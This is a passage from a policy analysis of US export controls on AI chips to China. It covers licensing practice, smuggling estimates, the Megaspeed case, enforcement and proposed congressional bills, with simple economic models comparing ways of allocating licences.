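The November 2026 restrictions on rented computing power are stronger evidence that Nvidia doesn't control policy. Jefferies estimated that they threatened tens of billions of dollars of sales, even if Nvidia expected to replace those sales. BIS announced the restrictions four days after Huang resigned, but officials had probably started drafting such a complicated rule before he left. Still, a government can favour a company one year and restrict its customers the next, especially after a scandal.

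How carefully officials checked the buyers matters more for safety than who benefited from the H200 decision. Meeks also alleges that the administration "did not carefully vet and reject" H200 applications. If he is right, favouritism could have caused the kind of harm that C represents. The licence records give his concern some support, but a staff shortage can also cause careless vetting.

### Costs beyond the individual licence

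BIS has lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, since 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*, which cites reporting by Bloomberg. Kessler reportedly insisted on examining nearly every licence application himself and told companies to "simply call him" for approval. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that the number of licences BIS processed fell by about 25% and that reviews stretched to several months.

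A backlog makes personal access valuable even if nobody takes a bribe. Suppose BIS used to process applications as fast as they arrived, and its pace then fell by a quarter. After a year, the unprocessed applications would equal a quarter of a year's arrivals. At the slower pace, clearing them would take

$$\frac{0.25}{0.75} = \frac{1}{3} \text{ of a year}$$

A new applicant would wait about four months. If chips lose 30% of their value a year, as in the earlier calculation, that delay costs about $34 million on a $300 million batch. A company that can reach Kessler by phone may avoid the loss, while a smaller rival waits. Running the process through one person makes favours easier to give and harder for others to notice. Kessler may simply have been trying to keep control of difficult decisions, though, and the delays also hurt Nvidia and AMD.

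Ignoring staff's advice has a similar effect. Staff who believe nobody will act on a warning have less reason to write one, and the most experienced can easily find other work. In *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026), Representative Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat who helps oversee export controls, blames much of the dysfunction on leaders' "baseless distrust" of career staff. She is a political opponent of the administration, but the concern isn't only partisan. A former official quoted in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) compared the loss of expertise to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". Even if an honest leader later wanted to tell A from C, fewer staff would be able to do it.

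The Wire China also describes US technology policy towards China as "at the whim of the president". Companies had reason to agree after the administration blocked the H20, reversed the decision within months and then allowed the much stronger H200. A company deciding where to build a data centre has to guess what the rules will be years ahead. If it thinks one conversation can change them, it may spend more on access to the president and less on the security and customer checks that would help it qualify under published rules.

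Favouritism could also reduce the help the United States gets from its allies. The Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China partly at American request, which loses their own companies business. Their governments will find that harder to defend at home if voters think other countries can buy their way around American controls. Just Security notes that the July 2026 rule put the UAE in the same category as long-standing NATO allies. Malaysia had introduced permits and disclosure rules for AI chips and still faced a new US licence requirement in November. BIS may have had good security reasons to treat the two countries differently, but Malaysian officials can't see its deliberations, only the Emirati investment and the Emirati chips.

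## Smuggling and uneven enforcement

Smugglers also decide who gets controlled chips. They sell to buyers who will pay more than the official price and accept some risk, whatever the licensing criteria. In the earlier example, this favours C, the military-linked buyer, because it values the chips most. But it also favours ordinary companies that can't get a licence or don't want to wait for one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) mentions a broker who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical-appliance company.

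Resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges. Sellers in China can find customers fairly openly, because selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal there. In 2024, one newspaper investigation found more than 70 distributors and another found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

A smuggled chip comes without licence conditions, so its buyer hasn't had to describe the building's security, disclose remote users or rule out military work. Smuggling can therefore make a use less safe even when the user could have got a licence. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that Alibaba, which BIS approved for 75,000 H200s, obtained servers from one alleged smuggling scheme. Prosecutors haven't yet proved their claims in that case.

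### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods, one starting from chips that went missing outside China and the other from chips on sale inside it.

For the first method, Epoch AI added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false claims and chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for smuggling that nobody had discovered. In simplified form:

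$$S = \frac{a \times r}{d}$$

Here *a* is the alleged quantity, *r* the share of it that reached China and *d* the share of all smuggling that has been detected. Suppose half of the alleged 300,000 arrived. If a quarter of all smuggling has been detected, Epoch AI's middle assumption, the total is 600,000. If only 10% has been detected, the total is 1.5 million, and if 80% has, it is about 190,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from *d*, which Epoch AI had to guess partly from detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

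Two cases make up 89% of the compute allegedly smuggled. One involves employees of the server maker Super Micro (141,000 H100 equivalents) and the other involves Megaspeed (111,000). If all of Megaspeed's missing chips turned out to be in a warehouse in Malaysia, the alleged total would fall to about 171,000 H100 equivalents.

The second method multiplies the number of vendors in China by how much each sells. Its median is slightly higher, at 700,000, but it relies partly on an earlier model by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). That model estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. A ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025 also started from the CNAS figure. The three estimates are close, but their agreement is weaker confirmation because the researchers did not work independently.

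The research firm SemiAnalysis gave a larger figure in November 2026, claiming that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China and that the Commerce Department had come to a similar conclusion. Tom's Hardware converts this to 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s, using the power of the chips alone. A whole H200 server draws about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, which would lower the H200 figure to 1.2 million. SemiAnalysis hasn't explained its method, so it is hard to know which conversion is right or how reliable the claim is.

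China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, since smugglers had to deceive Malaysian officials but had less reason to deceive Chinese ones. Customs figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

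| Route into China | Period | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling, estimated total | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Statistical model |
| Smuggling, public allegations | 2024–2025 | Almost 300,000 H100 equivalents | Indictments and journalism |
| Legal H20 imports | 2024 to April 2025 | About 220,000 H100 equivalents | Sales of almost $18 billion |
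| Approved H200s and MI325Xs | December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 chips | BIS licence records |
| Licensed Nvidia sales | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Perhaps 80,000 H200s | Sales of $2.4 billion at $30,000 a chip |

By the median estimate, smugglers had brought about eight times as much computing power into China by the end of 2025 as Nvidia sold there under licence in its main quarter of H200 deliveries. The low estimate is more than three times that quarter's licensed sales. But if every approved chip had reached China, licensed deliveries would have exceeded the median estimate for smuggling.

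### The argument that smuggling is too small to matter

In November 2025, Jensen Huang called smuggling "incredibly hard to do" and said that reports of it had turned out to be untrue, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Three months later, David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, told Congress, "yes, there is chip smuggling", as *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push* reports. Huang no longer denied the smuggling when he testified in December 2026.

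A better version of the argument is that smuggling happens but the amounts are minor. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, searched procurement and trade records and found only 56 restricted chips at Chinese universities and research institutes, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is only about 3% of the world's total for AI. According to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026), the Institute for Progress assumed that smugglers would take 276,000 chips in 2026, or 4% of the number American companies planned to produce.

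The C4ADS figures can't support the argument, because they count only chips that someone named in an available document. The percentages are more useful, but they compare smuggling with the wrong total. The controls are meant to limit China's computing power, so the relevant question is how much of that power is smuggled. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100 equivalents by making chips or buying them legally. The smuggled share is then

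$$\frac{S}{S + 1.2\text{ million}}$$

That comes to 19% at the low end of the range, 35% at the median and 57% at the high end. The share is smaller if the total includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts that larger total at about 2.7 or 2.8 million H100 equivalents, which would lower the median share to roughly a quarter.

These shares still overstate what China would lose if smuggling stopped. Some buyers would have rented chips in Malaysia or bought Huawei's instead. If they could have replaced two-thirds of the smuggled computing power, smuggling added only about 220,000 H100 equivalents. Many of the chips are also scattered among small buyers, who can't combine them to train a frontier model. But some military uses need only a few chips, so a small illegal market could meet their needs.

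On balance, the argument fails for the period through the end of 2025. Even the low estimate is larger than China's legal imports of H20s. Smuggling could also become more attractive now that the November 2026 rule has restricted rentals and Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s.

### Installers with empty offices

Smugglers can avoid licensing, and weak screening can let the wrong companies into licensed sales. Nvidia's licence applications named companies, including New Matrix and Maginfra, that might assemble its H200s into servers for the final buyers.

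New York Times reporters visited the addresses of both New Matrix and Maginfra. Their article, republished by The Business Times as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), describes New Matrix's address in a Beijing industrial park as an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory didn't list the company, and the property managers had no record of it. When Commerce approved New Matrix, its registered address was at a compound where thousands of other companies were registered on paper. At Maginfra's address, the reporters found a small locked room with a few chairs and empty desks, and the building's receptionists had never heard of the company.

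Both companies have links to organisations on the Entity List. Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that the US government listed in 2024. Maginfra shares staff and patents with Inspur, a server maker that the government listed for working with the Chinese military.

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called both companies "fake companies" and fronts for smuggling, according to Freedom Bunker (2026). That goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has shown that either company diverted a chip, and BIS had recorded no shipments under the approved licences by 11 May. Maginfra may not be fake. If analysts are right that it is an offshoot of Inspur, it has experienced engineers behind it, and the concern is that a blacklisted company could handle the chips under another name. A shell company with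 unknown owners poses a different risk, because officials wouldn't know who had the chips.

Either way, checking names against the Entity List wouldn't have been enough. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to confirm that no party to a sale is on the list, and neither company was. BIS had also suspended its rule extending restrictions to affiliates of listed organisations, though that rule might not have caught companies that share only staff or minority owners with them. Officials could have learned more by visiting the addresses, as the reporters did.

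Installers also matter because they hold the chips before the approved buyer does. Even if a buyer such as Tencent passes every check, an installer could send part of the order elsewhere.

### Megaspeed from 2023 to 2026

Megaspeed emerged in 2023, when the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road created an offshore unit in Singapore, according to Shilov in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion. It ran data centres in South-East Asia for Chinese customers including Alibaba, which US controls generally allowed at the time. US authorities suspected that some of the chips were going to China itself and opened an investigation in 2024.

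In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. Both dates come from a joint Commerce and Justice Department statement, summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). BIS checked a Megaspeed site in Singapore on 24 June, according to RedState's *House Foreign Affairs Is Pulling on a Thread* (2026). Singapore's police, who were running their own investigation, interviewed Megaspeed executive Alice Huang the same day and took her passport.

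That summer, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called BIS head Jeffrey Kessler to ask whether the agency was involved in her detention. It wasn't, according to the unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. In the following weeks, BIS told its investigators to send any request to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, a rule it applied to no other company. It also told them not to mention Megaspeed in outside communications.

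Teter emailed the investigators directly in August, saying Kessler had given him permission. They refused to meet him, and Kessler told them to continue by the book. Late in 2025, the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work and took over the case. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* notes that this sequence doesn't establish that Teter's contact caused the transfer. Prosecutors may have wanted to protect a criminal case, and some investigators feared contact with Nvidia could compromise their own case. The transfer doesn't explain the earlier restrictions on BIS staff.

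The main evidence of diversion is that Nvidia found about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's data centres, 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia later said it had inspected warehouses containing the missing hardware but wouldn't say how many chips it found, according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. An independently verified count of the chips in those warehouses could settle much of the dispute.

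Malaysian trade records from November 2025 also list at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, among Megaspeed's imports. If the chips arrived that month, the "no sell" list hadn't kept Nvidia's newest chips from the company. They could have come through a server maker. One of Megaspeed's main suppliers was Aivres, which sells servers in the American market and is owned by a sanctioned Chinese firm. Nvidia later named Aivres as a possible installer for H200s.

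Commerce received a classified warning about Megaspeed in May 2026, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*. Other agencies, including the Treasury, wanted the company on the Entity List. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the list on 23 November. The six include Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary that had lent Speedmatrix money. Alibaba calls Apex's listing "erroneous" and says Apex never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

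The listing may change little. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that it will have almost no effect because Commerce left out a designation that covers foreign-made goods, and a factory in Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so Megaspeed now faces a presumption of denial for them. That seems right for the best chips, but Malaysia and Singapore had come under a general licence requirement four days before the listing, so listing Megaspeed in 2025 would have mattered much more.

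Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that inspections by Nvidia and by US and Malaysian authorities found no violations, and that Singapore's investigation ended in 2026 without action against it. Jensen Huang said in October 2026 that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's deployed GPUs, but on 1 December he wrote more cautiously that Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge". A week earlier, Nvidia's Blackwell chips had turned up at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026). It has not been proven that Megaspeed supplied them.

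The case also shows how hard it can be to keep out a company that one check has caught. In April 2026, ten months after it stopped selling to Megaspeed, Nvidia applied to supply New Century Lettall. Nvidia says the application led to no shipments. Dhar reports that part of Lettall's ownership traces back to an investment firm that Alice Huang's sister controlled.

### What BIS has to enforce the rules with

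In February 2026, BIS had only 11 export control officers doing end-use checks overseas, according to Representative Kamlager-Dove. These checks confirm that goods reached the approved user, and the officers have to cover other controlled technology as well as chips. The bureau has lost about a fifth of its staff since 2024. Kessler has called the enforcement unit overburdened, and in July he defended a request for another $215 million, according to Legis1. That is more than BIS's total funding of about $191 million in fiscal year 2025.

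BIS says its enforcement is at an all-time high, and it collected about $278 million in penalties and related payments that year. But its large recent settlements, such as $252 million from Applied Materials, were with established American companies rather than smugglers. Separately, prosecutors have brought several big cases over AI servers.

| Case | Latest step | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
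| Hao Global, Texas | Guilty pleas, October 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s exported or intended for export | Admitted |
| Three people linked to Super Micro | US charges, March 2026 | $2.5 billion bought by an intermediary, at least $510 million of it allegedly diverted in a few weeks | Unproven |
| Owner of Earthmade Computer | US arrest announced, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | Unproven |
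| Nine people in Taiwan | Accused by Taiwanese authorities | 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China | Unproven |

The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* describes the Hao Global case. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* describes the other two American cases. Diario TI warns against assuming that everything the intermediary bought was diverted.

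Peters told Congress that penalties might need to start at four times the value of the illegal transaction. Suppose a broker buys a server for $300,000 and sells it in China for $600,000. The penalty would be $2.4 million, so a 12.5% chance of paying it would cancel the expected profit. If the authorities detect a quarter of smuggling, as Epoch AI assumes, they would have to punish at least half of the cases they detect. If the broker sold the server for $900,000, the price in China in October 2026, they would have to punish two-thirds. Even then, the penalty would deter only brokers with enough money to pay it.

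### What uneven enforcement does to every licence

A mistaken licence puts one batch of chips in the wrong hands. Uneven enforcement can affect chips that officials allocated well, because the expected penalty for reselling them depends on three things:

$$\text{expected penalty} = d \times e \times L$$

As before, *d* is the chance that a violation is detected and *L* is what the company then stands to lose. The new term, *e*, is the chance that the authorities act on what they find.

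In the three-applicant example, A, the online shop, will keep its chips only if the expected penalty for selling them exceeds 2. Suppose *d* is 10% and *L* is 30. If the authorities always act, the expected penalty is 3 and A keeps the chips. If they act half the time, it falls to 1.5 and A sells to C. The sale makes the world 18 worse off, just as licensing C by mistake would. If ten companies like A hold licences and enough buyers like C want their chips, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 makes the world 180 worse off, even though officials chose every recipient correctly.

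Some companies may think that only well-connected firms escape punishment. Those without connections would then keep their chips, but protected companies, which are the most likely to resell, would be drawn to apply for licences and have an advantage in getting them. At a price of 8, A gains 2 by using a batch honestly. A protected company with an expected penalty of 0.3 gains 3.7 by buying the batch and selling it to C, so it can spend more than A on winning the licence.

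The evidence for a general slowdown is stronger than the evidence that one company was protected. Commerce added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and Megaspeed's listing 13 months later. The Korea Times reports that it held back additions including DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. Shepardson and Freifeld report that Gregory Meeks called this gap the longest period in more than a decade without a new Chinese company on the list. The administration may have wanted to avoid upsetting China during trade talks, but a reseller would benefit from the delay whatever the reason.

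Prosecutions continued during the freeze, so *e* didn't fall to zero. But criminal cases are slow. Earthmade's alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, and the arrest came in October 2026. A listing can stop further sales while prosecutors are still collecting evidence. Without a listing, Megaspeed could keep receiving chips.

Licensed buyers in China have the most to gain from reselling. At the prices above, an approved company that paid $300,000 for a server could make $600,000, or $75,000 per chip, by selling it to a company that neither government had approved. Losing access to future H200s is a weak threat now that Nvidia has stopped shipping them. Tencent and ByteDance still have reason to be careful because they have billions of dollars of other Nvidia products on order, but a small licensed company with no such orders has much less to lose.

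## Other ways to allocate licences

A government could auction chip licences or allocate them by lottery, which would give officials fewer chances to grant favours. It could also let officials keep choosing the buyers but make them follow published criteria. The main bills in Congress instead leave the choice of buyers with the Commerce Department and add bans, checks and requirements to notify lawmakers.

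### Six designs and the three applicants

In the earlier example, the chip maker charges 8 for its one batch, so a licence is worth 2 to A (the online shop), 1 to B (the frontier developer) and 4 to C (the military-linked buyer). The table assumes that the winner can't resell the chips or rent them out, and that officials recognise C whenever a design requires them to check.

| Design | Who gets chips | Who gets the rent | External harm | Value minus harm | Room for favouritism |
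|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | C | Government 2, C 2 | 20 | −8 | Rules on who may bid |
| Fixed fee of 3 | C | Government 3, C 1 | 20 | −8 | Fee waivers |
| Lottery | Any of the three | The winner, 2.3 on average | 8 on average | 2.3 on average | Rules on who may enter |
| Published scoring | A | A, 2 | 0 | 10 | Marks and weights |
| Ceiling of a third of the batch each | All three | The buyers, 2.3 in total | 8 | 2.3 | Exemptions |
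| Screening, then an auction | A | Government 1, A 1 | 0 | 10 | The screening |

C wins the auction by paying slightly more than the 2 that A would pay. A corrupt official would have sold C the licence at the same price. The auction ends that kind of bribery because the official no longer has anything to sell, but sending the money to the Treasury doesn't reduce the harm.

Chinese import approval would also affect an auction of licences for China. A licence is worth little to a company that can't bring the chips in, so Chinese officials could decide the winner by telling one bidder that it will be allowed to import them.

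A fixed fee can drive out harmless buyers first, as the existing 25% charge can. If the fee is below 1, all three applicants still want the licence and someone has to choose among them. A fee equal to each buyer's external harm would work, because B would owe 4 and C would owe 20, far more than the licence is worth to either. But officials would need to know those harms to set the fee, and if they knew them, they could license A directly.

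Congress would probably have to authorise an auction or a fee, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee to consider a licence application.

Even in an honest lottery, C could improve its chance of winning by paying for extra entries. If it entered through eight shell companies while A and B entered once each, its chance would rise to 80% and the expected harm to 16.4. A lottery therefore still needs someone to check who owns the entrants.

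Published scoring works only as well as officials can judge safety. Suppose they give up to 50 points for economic value, in proportion to what the chips are worth to the applicant, and up to 50 for safety. A scores about 92 and C scores 50. If C passes itself off as a shopping company, it gets full marks for both and wins. Publishing the criteria makes it harder to cheat a rival out of its marks, but it also lets C see what to fake. Companies would also lobby over the weights. With 90 points for value and 10 for safety, C would beat A by 90 to 85 even if it described itself honestly.

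If harm rises in proportion to the number of chips, a ceiling of a third each produces the same harm as a lottery does on average. But harm may not rise in proportion. Training a frontier model takes a very large cluster, so a low ceiling could prevent most of B's harm, but C might still be able to crack passwords with only a few chips.

Screening followed by an auction looks best in the table, but if the screening misses C, C outbids everyone and the value falls from 10 to −8. If *m* is the probability of missing C, the expected value is 10 − 18*m*, by the same calculation as for G42's chips.

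A lottery among the cleared applicants would be worth 7.5 on average if the screening worked and 2.3 if it didn't. The auction is better only when *m*, the chance that the screening misses C, is below about 19%. Officials who would miss C more than one time in five should therefore use the lottery, because a wrongly cleared C would have a one-in-three chance of winning it but would be certain to win the auction.

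### Review of individual sales by Congress

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, every year for half a century, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act in the bill. Leaders hadn't yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the package.

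The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of AI Overwatch by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, explains that the bill as introduced would give Congress 30 days to block a licence with a joint resolution. This power would be weak in practice because the president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

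The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, has no such blocking procedure, but its conditions for approval are stricter than those in the January 2026 rule. At least 30 days before approving a licence, Commerce would have to send two committees the application, with the end user, quantity and conditions. It would also have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities, even indirectly, and that the US government has no information to the contrary. Commerce could hardly certify this for Tencent or Alibaba while the Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies.

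In the three-applicant example, the certification should exclude C if the government has information about its military links. It might also exclude B, because the military could use any models that B publishes. Nobody can prove what a company will never do, so even A could be a problem. Commerce would have to either refuse nearly everyone or certify things it doesn't know.

The April text would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until two weeks after Commerce gave Congress a national AI strategy. It sets no deadline for the strategy, so the department could prolong the freeze by delaying the strategy.

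A separate ban covers the best chips, including any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 21,000. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that were first marketed after 1 January 2026. The January rule already excludes chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more from case-by-case review, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can rewrite its own rule, whereas only Congress can change a law.

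It is unclear how long the ban would last. A July news report, reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks as *Tech* (2026), describes a cut from two years to 18 months. Eastland gives the length in December as at least 18 months, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the updated ban as permanent.

Brian Mast, the bill's House sponsor, wants Congress to have a say over chip sales similar to the one it has over arms sales. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, endorsed a post claiming the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA" against China. Presidents sometimes need to bargain quickly, but letting them trade away chip controls in negotiations also lets them do so in return for a favour.

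A more serious objection is that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes this as the strongest argument against the bills. It is less persuasive because Chinese officials already restrict H200 imports, partly to help domestic chip makers, so more American licences wouldn't necessarily mean more Nvidia chips in China.

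The 30-day notice period also costs the buyer about $9 million if a $300 million batch loses 30% of its value a year. The period doubles to 60 days for notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, which raises the cost to about $17 million.

Review by Congress would make a secret favour harder to arrange, because members of both parties would see the file. It would also give companies more people to lobby, and a committee member could press Commerce to refuse a licence to help the applicant's rival.

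### Priority for American buyers

Senators wrote the GAIN AI Act after the Trump administration let Nvidia sell the H20 to China. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) would have restricted exports of less advanced chips to countries of concern while American customers were waiting for the same chips.

According to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*, an exporter would have had to certify four things:

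- It had offered the chips to American buyers first.
- It had no backlog of American orders, and the export wouldn't create one.
- Foreign customers weren't getting better prices or terms.
- The foreign buyer wouldn't use the chips to compete with Americans outside its home market.

The Senate passed the measure in October 2025, but negotiators removed it from that year's final defence bill after Nvidia led a lobbying campaign with White House support. In a statement WBIW published as *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks's office claims that the January 2026 rule included the measure's core principles. That is partly true, because the rule protects American orders from delay, but it doesn't require Nvidia to offer the chips to American buyers first.

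Supporters of the bill point to the shortage of chips. In Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that any chip Nvidia had sold to China since 2022 would have left another customer short. Nvidia replied that the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist", because the H20s it sold to China were different from the chips American companies bought. Both can be right, because American customers may not want H20s, but the factory capacity used to make them might have produced chips they did want.

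Priority by nationality is a crude way to reduce harm. Suppose an American frontier developer values the batch at 8.5 and causes external harm of 4, for a net value of 4.5. The world gains 12.5 if the developer gets the batch instead of C, but loses 5.5 if the developer gets it instead of A. An American cloud company could also buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese tenant from a data centre in Texas, which the November 2026 limit on rentals doesn't prevent.

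The GAIN AI Act isn't among the bills cleared for the 2027 defence package. AI Overwatch contains a milder version, under which Commerce would certify that a licence wouldn't reduce the supply of chips to Americans. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, supports this, arguing that American firms "should not have to wait in line" behind Chinese ones.

### Location checks

The Chip Security Act would make it harder for buyers to pass chips on unnoticed, but it wouldn't choose the buyers. Under the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, Commerce would have up to a year to require a security mechanism on chips sent abroad, according to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The mechanism could be a signal from the chip or just periodic inspections. Chip makers would also have to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet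 Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, points out that "periodic" doesn't mean random. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can bring chips back for the day. Random requests would be much harder to prepare for, and Commerce could presumably require them without a change to the bill.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. The claim of infeasibility became harder to defend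 on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud customers abroad to use its own location software.

In the example, A resold its batch to C because its expected penalty under uneven enforcement was only 1.5. If location checks doubled the detection rate, the expected penalty would be 3 and A would keep the chips. However, A could still rent them to C without moving them, and location checks would not detect this.

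### Publishing licence decisions

BIS could publish licence decisions under any of these designs. The best argument for this is that Fotak and colleagues found no sign of favouritism in Commerce's steel and aluminium exemptions, whose requests were public. Publication would also let rivals and reporters check applicants, and they might have found the empty offices of two proposed H200 installers before Commerce approved those installers.

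Companies have legitimate reasons to object to disclosure. Competitors can learn how fast a company is expanding from a planned order of 75,000 chips, and other suppliers can use a list of approved customers to decide whom to approach. An exporter might not apply for a licence for a small sale if the application would expose a valuable customer.

Publishing refusals with reasons also carries risks. It could reveal what American intelligence knows about a buyer, and China might punish companies that had given BIS too much information. It might also turn a refusal that officials could have softened in private into a diplomatic dispute.

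Current law allows some disclosure short of routine publication. Commerce may release licensing information when doing so is in the national interest. It must also give licence files to the chair or senior minority member of the relevant committees on request, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025). These files include the conditions and the evidence behind each decision. A committee can make the records public, as Mast's did in November 2026, but publication then depends on who controls the committee.

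Commerce could instead publish each buyer, quantity and decision after six months, along with the number of chips shipped, and withhold prices and intelligence. The delay would protect most commercial plans, but rivals and reporters would learn of a bad licence too late to stop it, so publishing would help more with detecting favouritism than with preventing it. To prevent it, Commerce would have to publish at least the names of the proposed buyers and installers before deciding.

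### What each design would change

If buyers can freely resell chips or rent them out, the choice between an auction, a fee and a lottery mostly affects who collects the money. C ends up using the chips in each case because it values them most. Even without resale, a modest fee also mostly affects who collects the money if every licensed buyer would still pay it.

The effect of auctioning licences depends heavily on whether buyers would otherwise resell or rent out their chips. If BIS had auctioned the licences for China instead of apparently capping each buyer's order, Alibaba would probably have won more chips and Didi fewer. If Didi had planned to rent its spare chips to Alibaba, the auction would only have moved Didi's profit to the Treasury. But if Didi had planned to use them itself, the auction would have shifted computing power from ride-hailing to a leading AI developer, which American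 officials might well consider worse.

Screening, scoring and priority for Americans can change who receives chips, but they affect use only if the recipients have different plans and can't easily trade. Location checks help keep chips with the chosen recipient. Conditions on security and tenants can change how that recipient uses the chips, if someone checks that the recipient meets them.

Another approach is to build the limits into the chips, so that they apply regardless of owner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that caps the amount of computing or shuts down clusters above a set size. The paper aims to make a worldwide pause in dangerous AI training possible, and acknowledges that some of the mechanisms aren't ready. Such limits might stop A from training a frontier model on chips it bought for its shop,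 but they wouldn't stop C from cracking passwords on a handful of chips.
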